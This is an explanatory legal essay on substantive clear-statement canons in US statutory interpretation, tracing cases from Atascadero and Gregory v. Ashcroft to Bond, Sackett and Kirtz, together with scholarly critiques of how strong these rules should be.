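# Substantive Clear-Statement Canons in US Statutory Interpretation

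## What a clear-statement rule is and how strong it can be

In United States law, a clear-statement rule bars courts from giving a statute a certain effect unless its text clearly provides for that effect. These rules apply to effects that judges regard as unusually serious, such as exposing a state government to lawsuits or attaching new legal consequences to conduct that predates the statute. Congress usually has the power to produce such effects, but it must write plainly to do so. Judges created these rules, which belong to the canons of construction, the general rules and presumptions that judges use when reading statutes.

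A job dispute shows how such a rule works. In 1978 a California state hospital refused to hire Douglas Scanlon, who had diabetes and no sight in one eye, as a graduate student assistant recreational therapist. Scanlon sued, alleging that the hospital had rejected him solely because of his disabilities. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbade such discrimination in any program receiving federal money and provided remedies against "any recipient of Federal assistance". Regulations under the Act expressly counted states among the recipients.

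In *Atascadero State Hospital et al. v. Scanlon* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Scanlon could not sue, although most people reading those words would conclude that he could. States have sovereign immunity, a government's protection from being sued without its consent, and the Court reads the Eleventh Amendment to the Constitution as securing that protection in federal court. Congress can remove it in some circumstances, but the majority held that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute", and that a general permission to sue recipients of federal money was not specific enough.

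### How US courts read statutes

When two sides disagree about what a federal statute does, a judge normally starts with the ordinary meaning of the disputed words, often using a dictionary, and reads them in the context of the rest of the act. The judge may also consider the problem Congress set out to solve, how agencies have carried out the law, the canons of interpretation, and legislative history such as committee reports and floor speeches. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) describes the prevailing view that judges should interpret the law Congress made rather than make law themselves. The two main schools disagree about how to do this, with purposivists giving priority to the reading that advances the statute's purpose and textualists keeping mainly to the text.

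Textualism is the view that a statute means what a reasonable reader would take its enacted words to mean in context. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) quotes a well-known version by Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who located meaning in "the understanding of the objectively reasonable person" and not in the minds of legislators. Textualism is now the Supreme Court's dominant method, according to law professor Abbe Gluck in *The major debate over major questions in the tariffs decision is only the beginning* (2026). Textualists generally avoid legislative history, so when the words alone do not settle a case, canons become their main tool.

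Neither purposivism nor textualism easily explains why Scanlon lost. A purposivist would ask whether leaving states out weakens a law against disability discrimination, and it does. A textualist would ask what "any recipient" means to a competent reader. The majority got its result from a clear-statement canon.

Some canons, called semantic canons, are merely generalizations about how people use language. One is the rule of the last antecedent, under which a limiting phrase modifies only the item right before it. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) gives the example of a law with heavier penalties for anyone previously convicted of "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor". The Supreme Court applied the rule and held that the first two crimes need not have involved a minor. A judge who relies on a semantic canon is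 making an inference about English that can be wrong. A rival canon attaches the modifier to the whole list, and the choice between them depends on punctuation, structure and how alike the items are.

A substantive canon favors a value or outcome, whatever the statute's subject. Under the rule of lenity, for instance, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor because people deserve fair warning of what the law punishes, a reason that has little to do with grammar. Eidelson and Stephenson (2023) point out in *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* that whenever a substantive canon affects a decision, it must lead the court to a different result than the language alone would have.

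Their observation also suggests a way to test whether a canon decided a case, which is to remove the canon and see whether the result changes. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from "prohibiting the ability of any entity" to provide telecommunications services. Missouri had forbidden its own towns to provide them, and the majority held that "any entity" did not include the towns. Most of its reasoning concerned how strangely the law would otherwise operate, since lifting a state's ban gives a town neither the legal authority nor the money to run a telephone company. The majority added only afterwards that the text was not clear enough to disturb a state's control over its own subdivisions. Missouri would therefore have won without the clear-statement rule, whereas in *Atascadero* removing the rule would very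 probably have changed the result in Scanlon's favor.

### The working parts of a rule

Predicting the outcome under a clear-statement rule requires knowing four things about the rule, including its trigger and its presumption. The trigger is the feature of a case that makes the rule apply. In *Atascadero*, it was a private claim against a state in federal court. The presumption is what the court will assume unless the statute's text overcomes it. In *Atascadero*, the presumption was that Congress had left the state's immunity in place.

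Opinions tend to use adjectives such as "clear", "unequivocal" and "unmistakable" to describe the wording that overcomes the presumption, but these help a drafter less than examples do. In a case about Puerto Rico's financial oversight board, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) reported that it had found the standard for immunity met in only two situations: when a statute expressly strips immunity, and when it creates a legal claim and authorizes suit against a government on that claim.

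The remaining part is the point where the rule fails, which judges seldom announce. A court may not apply the rule in a case that seems to fit the trigger, or it may apply the rule and defeat an instruction that Congress was evidently trying to give. Both happened soon after *Atascadero*.

### The ladder of strength

Canons that favor the same value can differ greatly in force. In *Quasi-Constitutional Law* (1992), the law professors Eskridge and Frickey sorted canons by what it takes to defeat them, distinguishing presumptions, clear-statement rules and "super-strong" clear-statement rules. Tie-breakers are weaker than all three.

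A tie-breaker matters only if the text is still ambiguous after the court's ordinary reading, meaning that it has more than one reasonable interpretation in context. Lenity usually works this way. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), a man with a felony conviction received five years in prison for receiving a firearm, although another part of the same act provided only two years for the same conduct. The Court did not apply lenity because the overlap, though odd, did not make the statute ambiguous.

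A rebuttable presumption applies from the start, but the other side may overcome it with any persuasive evidence, including purpose and legislative history. State immunity once had roughly this level of protection. In 1973, the Court held that state employees could not sue their employer in federal court under a federal wage law. It noted that Congress had left the law's remedies section unchanged and that nothing in the legislative history mentioned immunity, so more favorable history might have changed the result.

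Under a clear-statement rule, only the statute's text counts as evidence of what Congress intended. Eskridge and Frickey's example is *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.*, a 1991 case about whether the federal ban on job discrimination protected Americans working abroad for American companies. The majority insisted on clear statutory language and found none. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall gathered considerable evidence that Congress expected the law to apply, and objected that the majority had turned an old presumption into something much harder to rebut.

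A super-strong clear-statement rule, the strictest kind, requires wording that specifically addresses the effect in question. General words fail even when their ordinary meaning covers the case, which is why Scanlon lost. A clear-statement rule differs from a presumption in which evidence a court will consider, and the super-strong kind also changes how the text must be worded.

### One invented law on all four rungs

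Suppose Congress enacts this: "No entity may operate a medical laboratory without a federal license, and any entity that does so shall pay a civil penalty." A state health department runs a laboratory without a license. Careful readers are 65% confident that "entity" covers state agencies and 35% confident that Congress meant only private operators. Courts do not score statutes in percentages, so these numbers and the bars in the table only illustrate the mechanism.

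| Rung | What the court considers | Bar for covering the state agency | Result at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | All evidence; the canon enters only near an even split | Above 55% | Covered |
| Rebuttable presumption | Text, purpose and legislative history | 70% | Not covered, unless other evidence raises the figure |
| Clear-statement rule | Text only | 85% | Not covered |
| Super-strong clear-statement rule | Text only, and it must name state agencies | No percentage is enough | Not covered |

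So the health department escapes on three rungs out of four, under a law that more likely than not covers it.

Now suppose there is also a committee report criticizing errors in state-run laboratories, and it raises overall confidence to 80%. That defeats the rebuttable presumption, so the department needs a license. On the two higher rungs, the report does not count, so confidence stays at 65%.

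Suppose Congress then amends the law to read "any entity, public or private". Confidence from the text alone rises to 90%, enough for an ordinary clear-statement rule. A court applying the super-strong rule could still decide for the state, because "public" might mean cities or federal hospitals and the text never mentions states. Adding "including an agency of a State" would satisfy even that rule. The last row has no percentage because the super-strong rule tests the form of the text, so a state can win even when readers are almost certain what Congress meant.

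### Before or after a finding of ambiguity

The tie-breaker row depends on a judgment call, because it treats 65% as clear enough. In the lecture *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers* (Kavanaugh 2018), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a justice, complained that no definitive guide exists for telling clear statutory language from ambiguous language. A judge who calls a text ambiguous whenever confidence is below 70% would find the laboratory law ambiguous, apply the tie-breaker and spare the health department the penalty. An equally confident colleague with a cutoff of 60% would uphold the penalty.

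The order of steps also matters. If the court may use its canon only after finding ambiguity, it first reads the law with its ordinary tools. If it concludes that state agencies are covered and that seems clear enough, it stops there and never reaches the canon. But if the court starts by assuming that state agencies fall outside the law, and then looks for text that clearly brings them in, the same 65% is not enough and the department wins. According to the Congressional Research Service, a judge may therefore think that the tools favor one reading and still adopt the second-best reading, because the best one lacks a clear statement.

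Gluck calls canons of the second kind "powerful hammers" because they shape the outcome from the start of a case. The justices now disagree about which canons apply only after a court finds a statute ambiguous. One of the disputed canons is the major questions doctrine, which requires executive officials to have clear congressional authorization for powers of extraordinary significance.

Starting with the canon also burdens the legislature. Gluck calls this burden a "clarity tax", a phrase she credits to Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Congress has to foresee specific situations and legislate for each, when it might have written one broad provision that also covered cases nobody had thought of. The drafters of the laboratory law presumably chose "entity" to avoid listing every kind of operator, but under a super-strong rule they would have to list at least some of them.

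### How the super-strong rules appeared, and the case against them

Eskridge and Frickey identified the super-strong rules by comparing how the Supreme Court used canons rooted in the Constitution during its 1975 through 1980 Terms and during the decade from 1981 to 1991. In the earlier period, the Court often used these canons to protect individuals, but skipped them when it wished. In the 1980s, it became less interested in the canons that protect individuals and much more demanding about those that protect the structure of government, especially the position of the states.

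*Atascadero* is one of Eskridge and Frickey's main examples. Another is *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), on state judges and a federal age-discrimination law, where the majority wanted to be "absolutely certain" of what Congress intended. Both opinions state their strict standard openly. A third example, *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), is weaker. A statute directed the executive branch to certify foreign nationals whose fishing operations "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation program. Japan's whalers regularly exceeded the international limits, but the Court held that certification was not required. Eskridge and Frickey find this reading of the text so strained that they infer a super-strong rule protecting the president's power over foreign affairs. That is plausible, but a strained reading can have other causes, including deference to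 the officials who administer the statute, which they also discuss. They did not count cases, so their evidence establishes that the stricter standard existed by 1991 but gives little indication of how often it decided cases.

Eskridge and Frickey were most struck that the Court applied its strictest clear-statement rules to protect the states. Earlier in 1985, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*, the Court had largely given up enforcing constitutional limits on federal regulation of the states and left the matter to politics. Eskridge and Frickey called the result "quasi-constitutional law," under which Congress may legislate as it likes, but only in extraordinarily specific words. They conceded that there is a good case for this approach. Courts cannot easily enforce some constitutional values directly, and requiring explicit text makes Congress confront those values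 while leaving it the last word.

They still objected, first on grounds of coherence. The Court decided *Garcia* as it did because judges had found no workable way to say which state functions deserve protection, and because the states can defend themselves in the national political process. If those reasons are good, they also count against a clear-statement rule for the same functions. The Court also applied the rule unevenly. On the day it decided *Gregory*, it held in *Chisom v. Roemer* that the Voting Rights Act governs elections of state judges, and the majority did not cite the *Gregory* rule. The obvious reply is that a vague boundary does less harm when Congress can correct a mistake with an ordinary statute, but the strength of that reply depends on how easily Congress can do so.

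Eskridge and Frickey gave the example of the Education of the Handicapped Act of 1975, where by their count Congress needed three statutes and fifteen years to achieve what it probably thought it had done at the outset. The 1975 act contained language about suits against states, and its Senate sponsor had confirmed on the record that such suits were possible. This was probably enough by the standards of 1975, but *Atascadero* raised the standard ten years later. Congress overrode *Atascadero* in 1986 with a provision that a state "shall not be immune under the Eleventh Amendment" from suits under the disability statutes. Then a family's claim against Pennsylvania for private school tuition, begun under the older law, reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989). The Court held that the 1975 act had not removed the state's immunity. The 1986 provision did not apply to the case,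 and the majority cited it as a sign of what the earlier act lacked. Congress overrode that decision too, in 1990.

They call this "extraordinarily countermajoritarian", meaning that unelected judges had frustrated an elected legislature. That is fair, though much of the harm came from the change of standard between 1975 and 1985. Once Congress knew what the Court wanted, it could comply by adding a single sentence to a statute. Congress still has to pass that sentence, and if the president sides with the Court and vetoes it, an override takes two-thirds of both houses, the same majority needed to propose a constitutional amendment.

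Eskridge and Frickey's last complaint is that the Court chose to protect private business arrangements over regulation, state sovereignty over national policy, and executive rulemaking over acts of Congress. A reader who values state autonomy has no reason to accept this complaint, which is more about the choice of values than the technique of requiring clear statements. Eskridge and Frickey were willing to see courts demand explicit text in other cases. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a regulation that barred doctors in a federally funded program from discussing abortion with their patients. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She would have read the statute not to authorize the regulation, so that Congress would have to legislate more explicitly before any court faced the constitutional question. Eskridge and Frickey thought she had the better argument.

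## Federal laws that intrude on state government

In *Gregory v. Ashcroft*, O'Connor (1991) wrote for a majority that courts should not read a federal statute to upset the usual balance between federal and state power unless Congress has made that intention plain. She took much of her wording from *Atascadero*, which concerned state immunity from suit, but the new rule could apply more broadly, whenever a federal law interfered with something states normally decide for themselves.

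### Missouri's judges

Missouri's constitution required all judges except municipal ones to retire at seventy. Ellis Gregory and Anthony Nugent were state judges whom governors had appointed and voters had kept in office in yes-or-no votes. They sued the governor, John Ashcroft, under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which forbids employers to discharge anyone aged forty or over because of age. In 1974 Congress had extended the Act's definition of "employer" to include "a State or political subdivision of a State". Missouri was plainly an employer removing the two men because of their age.

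Another part of the 1974 amendments excluded some people from the definition of "employee": elected officials, their personal staff, their immediate legal advisers, and any "appointee on the policymaking level". The case depended on whether a judge was such an appointee.

Gregory and Nugent argued that judges decide cases and do not make policy. They also invoked a semantic canon, under which a word takes its meaning from the words around it. The neighboring terms, "personal staff" and "immediate advisers", describe people who work closely with an elected official, so they argued that a policymaking appointee should be someone who does too. Ashcroft answered that Missouri's judges develop the common law case by case, write procedural rules, and supervise the bar.

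O'Connor found some merit in both arguments. The exception refers to appointees "on the policymaking level" rather than appointees who make policy, so a job with discretion over important public matters might qualify. But she admitted that the phrase was "an odd way for Congress to exclude judges", when Congress could simply have written that judges are not employees. On an ordinary reading, the two judges might have had the slightly stronger argument.

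O'Connor wrote that the Court would not read the Act to cover judges "unless Congress has made it clear that judges are included". It did not require a plain statement that they were excluded. The exemption was broad enough to leave doubt, so the Act did not plainly cover judges, and Missouri won. Under this approach, Missouri had to show only that the exemption might apply, whereas an employer relying on an exemption normally has to show that it does.

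She gave two reasons for favoring the state. First, a state that sets the qualifications of its judges makes "a decision of the most fundamental sort for a sovereign entity". Second, because *Garcia* had left the states to protect themselves in national politics, judges had to be sure that Congress had actually decided to intrude. Otherwise, courts could read an ambiguous statute to displace state law when the states had not known to oppose it in Congress. This second reason is a fair answer to Eskridge and Frickey's charge that the rule is inconsistent with *Garcia*, since it treats the rule as a way of making the political process work.

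Eskridge and Frickey counted *Gregory* among the super-strong rules, but O'Connor wrote in that case that the Act need not mention judges, as long as it was "plain to anyone reading the Act" that it covered them. This test is less demanding than the one Scanlon failed, and closer to an ordinary clear-statement rule.

### The partial dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Missouri should win but rejected O'Connor's rule. He wrote that Congress had already made clear that the Act binds states as employers, and that the Act protected every employee it did not expressly exclude. In his view, requiring Congress to include judges a second time "turns the statute on its head".

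White also complained that the rule's scope was unclear. It might cover only the qualifications of state officials, or every function of state government. He added that the majority had not explained whether "plain to anyone reading" the statute meant that courts must now ignore its purpose and history.

Justice White thought the rule unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. In 1972, during debate on another civil rights law, Senator Sam Ervin had objected that the bill contained no exception for state judges. Congress later added an exception identical to this one, and White inferred that it was meant to include them. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, examined the same words and much of the same debate and concluded that the exception did not cover state judges, because it was limited to officials who work closely with whoever appointed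 them.

Seven justices voted for Missouri, but only five adopted the rule. White reached the same result without a canon, and the lower courts had mostly agreed with his reading. It is harder to know whether the other five justices would have reached it without the rule. O'Connor's remark about the odd drafting suggests that she, at least, found the question close.

### An earlier root in a gun case

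O'Connor took part of her reasoning from *United States v. Bass* (1971). The statute in *Bass* punished any felon who "receives, possesses, or transports in commerce or affecting commerce" a firearm. Prosecutors proved that Bass possessed guns but did not try to connect them with interstate commerce, arguing that the commerce phrase applied only to "transports".

The Court found the sentence ambiguous and required a commercial link for all three verbs. It relied partly on lenity, but also on the fact that the prosecutors' reading would turn conduct that states already punished into a federal crime. It would not assume that Congress wanted that change without a clear statement. In the passage that O'Connor repeated, the Court explained that this requirement assures that the legislature has "in fact, faced" the issue.

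In *Bass*, concern for the states helped the Court choose between two readings of a statute it had already found ambiguous, while in *Gregory* that concern shaped the interpretive question from the start.

### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

The rule's most awkward application came in a 2014 case. After learning that her husband had made another woman pregnant, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she pleaded guilty while reserving her right to appeal. The court sentenced her to six years in prison.

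Congress had passed the statute to carry out an international treaty against chemical weapons. The statute defined a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, and a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). It made exceptions for peaceful purposes, such as farming, research and medicine, but not for revenge. The appeals court remarked that the definition could cover the contents of every kitchen cupboard in America, and upheld the conviction.

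All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn Bond's conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover her conduct. He first had to find the statute ambiguous, and he gave three reasons. Its definition of "chemical weapon" was improbably broad for a term that calls to mind warfare, not a feud between neighbors. A literal reading would have serious consequences for the states' control of criminal law. Nothing in the underlying treaty, which concerned warfare and terrorism, made such a reading necessary. Roberts concluded that the Court could insist on "a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes", and he found none.

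Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it "clear beyond doubt" that the statute covered what Bond did. He would have held instead that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under the treaty. The law firm Wiggin and Dana reports that he called the majority's method "result-driven antitextualism". Since Congress had defined "chemical weapon", he saw no reason to ask what the phrase ordinarily means. He also complained that, after the majority's rewriting, nobody could tell exactly what the statute prohibits.

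Suppose a lease bans "dangerous animals" and defines them as "any animal capable of causing injury", and a tenant's hamster bites a visitor. The definition covers the hamster, but most readers would doubt that the landlord meant to ban it, largely because of the words "dangerous animals". This is roughly Roberts's argument. Scalia would reply that people write definitions precisely so that readers will not rely on their own idea of a dangerous animal.

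The hamster example makes Roberts's reading more reasonable than Scalia allowed, but it also makes the clear-statement rule look less necessary. A reader can reach the sensible result without any principle about the limits of a landlord's power. Roberts's argument might have succeeded without the states' interests, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett have since disagreed about how to understand the case.

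Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* argues that even if a clear statement was necessary, Congress had supplied one in its broad definition. The Dorf on Law post *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (2014) discusses the majority's claim that far-reaching consequences can make a text ambiguous. It warns that Roberts may have planted a "time bomb", a freestanding rule requiring Congress to speak plainly whenever it regulates an area that traditionally belongs to the states.

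### Prisons and wetlands

Sixteen years before *Bond*, the Court was much easier to satisfy. Ronald Yeskey was sentenced to 18 to 36 months in a Pennsylvania prison. The sentencing court recommended him for a boot camp that would have made him eligible for parole in six months, but officials refused to admit him because of his history of high blood pressure. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which forbids any "public entity" to discriminate against a qualified person with a disability.

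In *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey*, Pennsylvania invoked *Gregory* and lost unanimously. Scalia (1998) assumed without deciding that *Gregory*'s clear-statement rule applied to prisons and found it "amply met". The Americans with Disabilities Act defined a public entity to include "any department, agency, special purpose district, or other instrumentality of a State", which clearly covers a prison system. Unlike the statute in *Gregory*, the Act had no exception that cast doubt on this coverage.

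Pennsylvania also argued that prisoners do not receive "benefits" from prison "programs" in the usual sense, and that words like "participation" imply a free choice. Scalia answered that prisons offer medical services and educational programs, that a court can order an addict to participate in drug treatment, and that the boot camp was voluntary in any case. He assumed for the sake of argument that Congress had never thought about prisons, but wrote, quoting an earlier case, that applying unambiguous words to a situation nobody anticipated shows breadth, not ambiguity.

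Courts still cite *Yeskey*. In a 2025 suit against Maryland's corrections department, a federal district court in the state quoted its holding that state prisons "fall squarely within" the ADA's definition of "public entity", according to Go Syfert's citation index, *Pennsylvania Dep't of Corr. v. Yeskey*.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) was much more demanding in *Sackett v. EPA*. Michael and Chantell Sackett wanted to build a house on a lot in Idaho, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them the lot contained protected wetlands. The Clean Water Act of 1972 restricts the discharge of pollutants, including fill dirt, into "the waters of the United States", and a 1977 amendment refers to wetlands "adjacent" to such waters. Regulators had been following a test that Justice Anthony Kennedy proposed in 2006, which covered a wetland if it had a "significant nexus" with navigable water,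 meaning that the wetland, alone or together with similar land in the region, significantly affected the water's chemical, physical or biological condition.

All nine justices agreed that the Sacketts' land fell outside the Act. Five of them, in an opinion by Alito, limited the Act's coverage of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to covered waters. Alito argued mainly from the text. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Environmental Law Leading Case*, he gave further reasons for not deferring to the EPA's broader regulation, including that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to alter the balance of federal and state authority over private property. The American Bar Association's *Does Sackett Bring Clarity to Waters of the United States* adds that he relied on the states' primary role in regulating land and water, and on the vagueness of a rule that carried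 criminal penalties.

Justice Elena Kagan thought the text favored the EPA. The New York Sun's *Supreme Court’s Effort To Define ‘Water’ Unleashes Flood of Controversy* quotes her point that in ordinary English one thing can be adjacent to another when it is merely nearby. She called the majority's canon a "pop-up clear-statement rule". E&E News' *‘Thumb on the scale’* reports that she had made the same complaint a year earlier in a case about the EPA's power over greenhouse gases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote separately, also thought "adjacent" plainly covered more than wetlands that touch the water.

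The rule had also expanded before *Sackett*. In a 2020 decision about a pipeline under the Appalachian Trail, Thomas wrote that Congress must speak with exceptional clarity to change the balance of power between the federal government and the states, or the government's power over private property. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Honing a New Weapon Against Federal Agencies* points out that he cited only *Gregory*, which was about who may serve as a state judge and had nothing to do with private property.

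### What separates the cases

Scalia's explanation for the different results in *Gregory* and *Yeskey* is convincing. The statute in *Gregory* contained an exception that might have covered the people in question, and the statute in *Yeskey* did not. But this does not explain *Bond*, where none of the exceptions applied and the majority found the definition ambiguous because it was so broad. In *Yeskey*, the Court treated breadth as a sign that the text means what it appears to mean. The *Bond* majority saw extreme breadth as a reason for doubt, though Scalia held to the view he had taken in *Yeskey*.

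The importance of the state's interest does not explain the results either. The Court wrote in 1973 that it was hard to imagine an activity in which a state has a stronger interest than running its prisons. Yet it later accepted general words as enough to apply a federal law to state prisons, though not to protect a wetland.

A better explanation is that the statutes regulated different parties. The age discrimination and disability laws applied to states themselves, so Congress naturally mentioned states, and a court could check whether it had. The chemical weapons and water laws applied mostly to private conduct, and intruded on the states only by entering a field that states also regulate. Drafters have no obvious wording to authorize that kind of intrusion. In the weapons statute, Congress would have had to write something like "including purely local assaults", which few drafters would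 think of. A standard that sounds the same is therefore much harder to meet in the second kind of law, and in *Bond* and *Sackett* the Court came close to applying the super-strong rules without naming them.

Some of the difference is probably due to how surprised the judges were. A six-year sentence for a thumb burn, under a treaty about chemical warfare, seemed incredible to all nine. But surprise depends on what a judge considers normal, and Kavanaugh objected in *Sackett* that the federal government had long regulated adjacent wetlands.

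### Can anyone define a traditional state function?

From 1976 to 1985, the Court held that Congress could not regulate states in areas of "traditional governmental functions", and lower courts had to decide which functions qualified. Before the Court abandoned that rule in *Garcia*, lower courts had decided that licensing drivers was a protected function but regulating traffic on public roads was not.

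Somin (2006) argues in *A False Dawn for Federalism* that clear-statement rules have revived the problem of deciding which responsibilities belong to the states. Education, criminal law and land use are the standard examples, but Congress now legislates extensively in all three. If the "usual" balance between federal and state power means current practice, hardly any new federal law upsets it. Somin quotes Thomas Merrill, a leading defender of the rule, who concedes that "no set formula is possible" and recommends relying on historical experience and common sense. Somin replies that judges with different politics will draw different lessons from history and disagree about what is common sense.

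This objection is serious against the broad version of the rule, which covers whole fields of regulation, but weaker against the narrow version. The narrow version concerns how a state is organized, including who may hold its highest offices and how it controls its own towns. A court can recognize such questions without a theory of which state functions are traditional. If the Court had answered White by confining *Gregory* to them, the rule would be reasonably predictable. Even then, judges would have to apply it consistently, and the majority in *Chisom* did not apply it.

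### Whether the rules protect the states

Somin also doubts that the rules help the states much. He starts from *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Court let Congress ban homegrown marijuana that patients used as medicine under California law. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate economic activity and defined "economic" to include producing, distributing or consuming commodities. Somin observes that eating dinner at home is economic activity by that definition. If Congress can regulate almost anything, no constitutional balance remains for a statute to upset, so nothing triggers the rule.

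The Supreme Court made little use of the clear-statement rule for federal laws that intrude on state government in two 2006 cases. In *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the federal government tried to use drug laws against doctors who assisted suicides that Oregon permitted. The government lost, but the majority said that it did not need to consider a clear-statement rule. In *Rapanos v. United States*, a wetlands case, Justice Scalia's opinion, which only three other justices joined, mentioned the rule briefly and in a weaker form that assumed the statute was ambiguous.

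Later cases have gone against this forecast. *Bond* and *Sackett* both relied on the rule after Somin wrote, and *Sackett* used stronger wording than *Rapanos* had. The Court has also found some limits on the commerce power since *Raich*, most notably in 2012, when five justices concluded that the power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance. But the Court has kept applying the rule without a good account of when it applies, so that part of Somin's criticism still holds.

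Somin also argues that state officials often welcome federal power, for example because a uniform national rule spares them from competing with other states for residents and businesses. Clear-statement rules are supposed to warn officials about a coming intrusion so that they can lobby against it. But a rule that protects state governments from surprises might make them readier to support new federal programs. This assumes that the rules reduce uncertainty, and Somin admits that there is no systematic evidence on whether they do. He also concedes that the rules may slow the growth of federal power slightly, encourage better drafting and have few drawbacks.

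Defenders of the rules can accept much of this and still reply, as the Court did in *Bass*, that Congress must at least face the question. The history of the chemical weapons law supports them, because it suggests that nobody had considered whether the law would cover a local crime such as poisoning a doorknob. The Congressional Research Service found that the debates over the treaty were mainly about foreign inspectors in American factories and whether other countries would disarm. The Senate attached pages of conditions, none of them about the criminal penalties that the treaty required. Congress then passed the statute near the end of an appropriations measure of more than 900 pages.

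The same history shows that a clear-statement rule cannot ensure that Congress debates an intrusion on the states, because courts applying the rule look for words in the statute. Ervin discussed state judges on the Senate floor in 1972, but this did not help Gregory and Nugent because the text was still unclear. A single line about local assaults in those 900 pages would presumably have satisfied the majority in *Bond*, even if no senator had read it.

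## Suing governments: waivers of sovereign immunity

A government can waive its sovereign immunity by consenting to suit. Congress can also abrogate another government's immunity, which means removing it without that government's consent. When someone sues a federal agency, the court asks whether Congress has waived the immunity of the United States. When the defendant is a state, a tribe or a foreign country, the court usually asks whether Congress has abrogated the defendant's immunity.

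Waiving federal immunity and abrogating state immunity both require unmistakably clear text, and courts freely cite cases about one when deciding the other. But as Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in the Supreme Court's *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024), Congress may waive federal immunity whenever it likes, while it can abrogate a state's immunity only under certain constitutional powers, which do not include its power over interstate commerce. When a state is sued, judges therefore ask first whether the text is clear and then whether Congress had the power. In 2000, for instance, the Court held that Congress had clearly exposed states to damages under the age discrimination law that the Missouri judges invoked in *Gregory*, but lacked the power to do so.

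### A loan already repaid

Reginald Kirtz borrowed from the Rural Housing Service, a division of the Department of Agriculture, and by his account had repaid the loan in full by mid-2018. The department kept telling TransUnion, a credit reporting company, that he was behind on his payments. Kirtz alerted TransUnion, which notified the department, but he alleged that the department did nothing. He sued for damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the department claimed immunity.

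None of the provisions Kirtz relied on refers to immunity. One requires a "person" who supplies credit information to investigate disputes and correct mistakes. Two others let consumers sue "any person" who willfully or negligently fails to do so. Congress had defined "person" to include any government agency in 1970, twenty-six years before it created these duties. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these provisions together waived immunity. If a statute creates a claim and explicitly allows it against a government, dismissing the suit would cancel what Congress had authorized.

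The government argued first that Congress needed a separate provision about immunity, and then that a provision could waive immunity only if it would otherwise have no purpose. The provisions in this case would have failed the second test, because consumers could still have used them to sue private lenders. Gorsuch replied that either rule would come close to requiring "magic words", which the Court had repeatedly declined to do.

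The lawyers also objected to the cross-reference. They conceded that the waiver would have been clear if Congress had copied the definition of "person" into the provisions on lawsuits, but argued that a general definition elsewhere in the Act was not enough. That position was hard to defend after the concession, because a definition means the same thing wherever Congress puts it. Finally, they pointed to a section that makes it a crime for "any person" to obtain credit information under false pretenses. They argued that "person" could not include the government there, because nobody can prosecute the United States. Gorsuch was willing to assume so, but he wrote that "absurdity is not contagious" and that an odd result in one section did not change the meaning of the others.

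Congress can therefore choose its own wording, and can even spread the waiver over several sections enacted decades apart, as long as the combined result is certain. It is less clear how certain the result must be. Before *Kirtz*, three federal appeals courts had found that the Act allowed such suits and two had found that it did not, yet all nine justices found that the Act unmistakably allowed them.

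### A standard that moved

The government also relied on *Atascadero*, and Gorsuch answered with the history behind that case. In *Parden v. Terminal Railway* (1964), the Court had let workers sue a railroad owned by Alabama under a law that applied to "every" interstate railroad and did not mention states. In the 1973 wage case, the Court found immunity, although Congress had amended the wage law so that its literal words covered some state agencies. *Atascadero* then required specific text.

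*Dellmuth v. Muth* completed the change in 1989. The Education of the Handicapped Act of 1975 allowed "any party aggrieved" by a decision about a child's schooling to go to federal court, and it placed most of its duties on the states. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, accepted that one could infer from these provisions that Congress expected states to be defendants. But he required an unequivocal declaration in the statute's text, which neither inference nor legislative history could replace. Congress had written the act before the standard changed, and it later overrode *Dellmuth*, as it had overridden *Atascadero*.

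Kennedy also remarked that the 1975 act mentioned neither the Eleventh Amendment nor state immunity, which might have suggested that Congress had to use those terms. Justice Antonin Scalia, whose vote Kennedy needed, wrote separately that Congress did not have to use them, as long as the text clearly subjected states to damages. On the same day, in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.*, the Court found such text in a hazardous-waste cleanup law whose definition of "person" included states.

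The Court has now adopted Scalia's view. In *Kirtz*, it read *Atascadero* to require only that Congress "at a minimum, mention the government" when it wants to allow damages. That is milder than the language of *Atascadero*, which required Congress to act "specifically", and it makes the immunity rule look less like the super-strong rule that Eskridge and Frickey described. Even under this reading, the 1975 act might not have overcome immunity, because its provision on lawsuits did not name the defendants.

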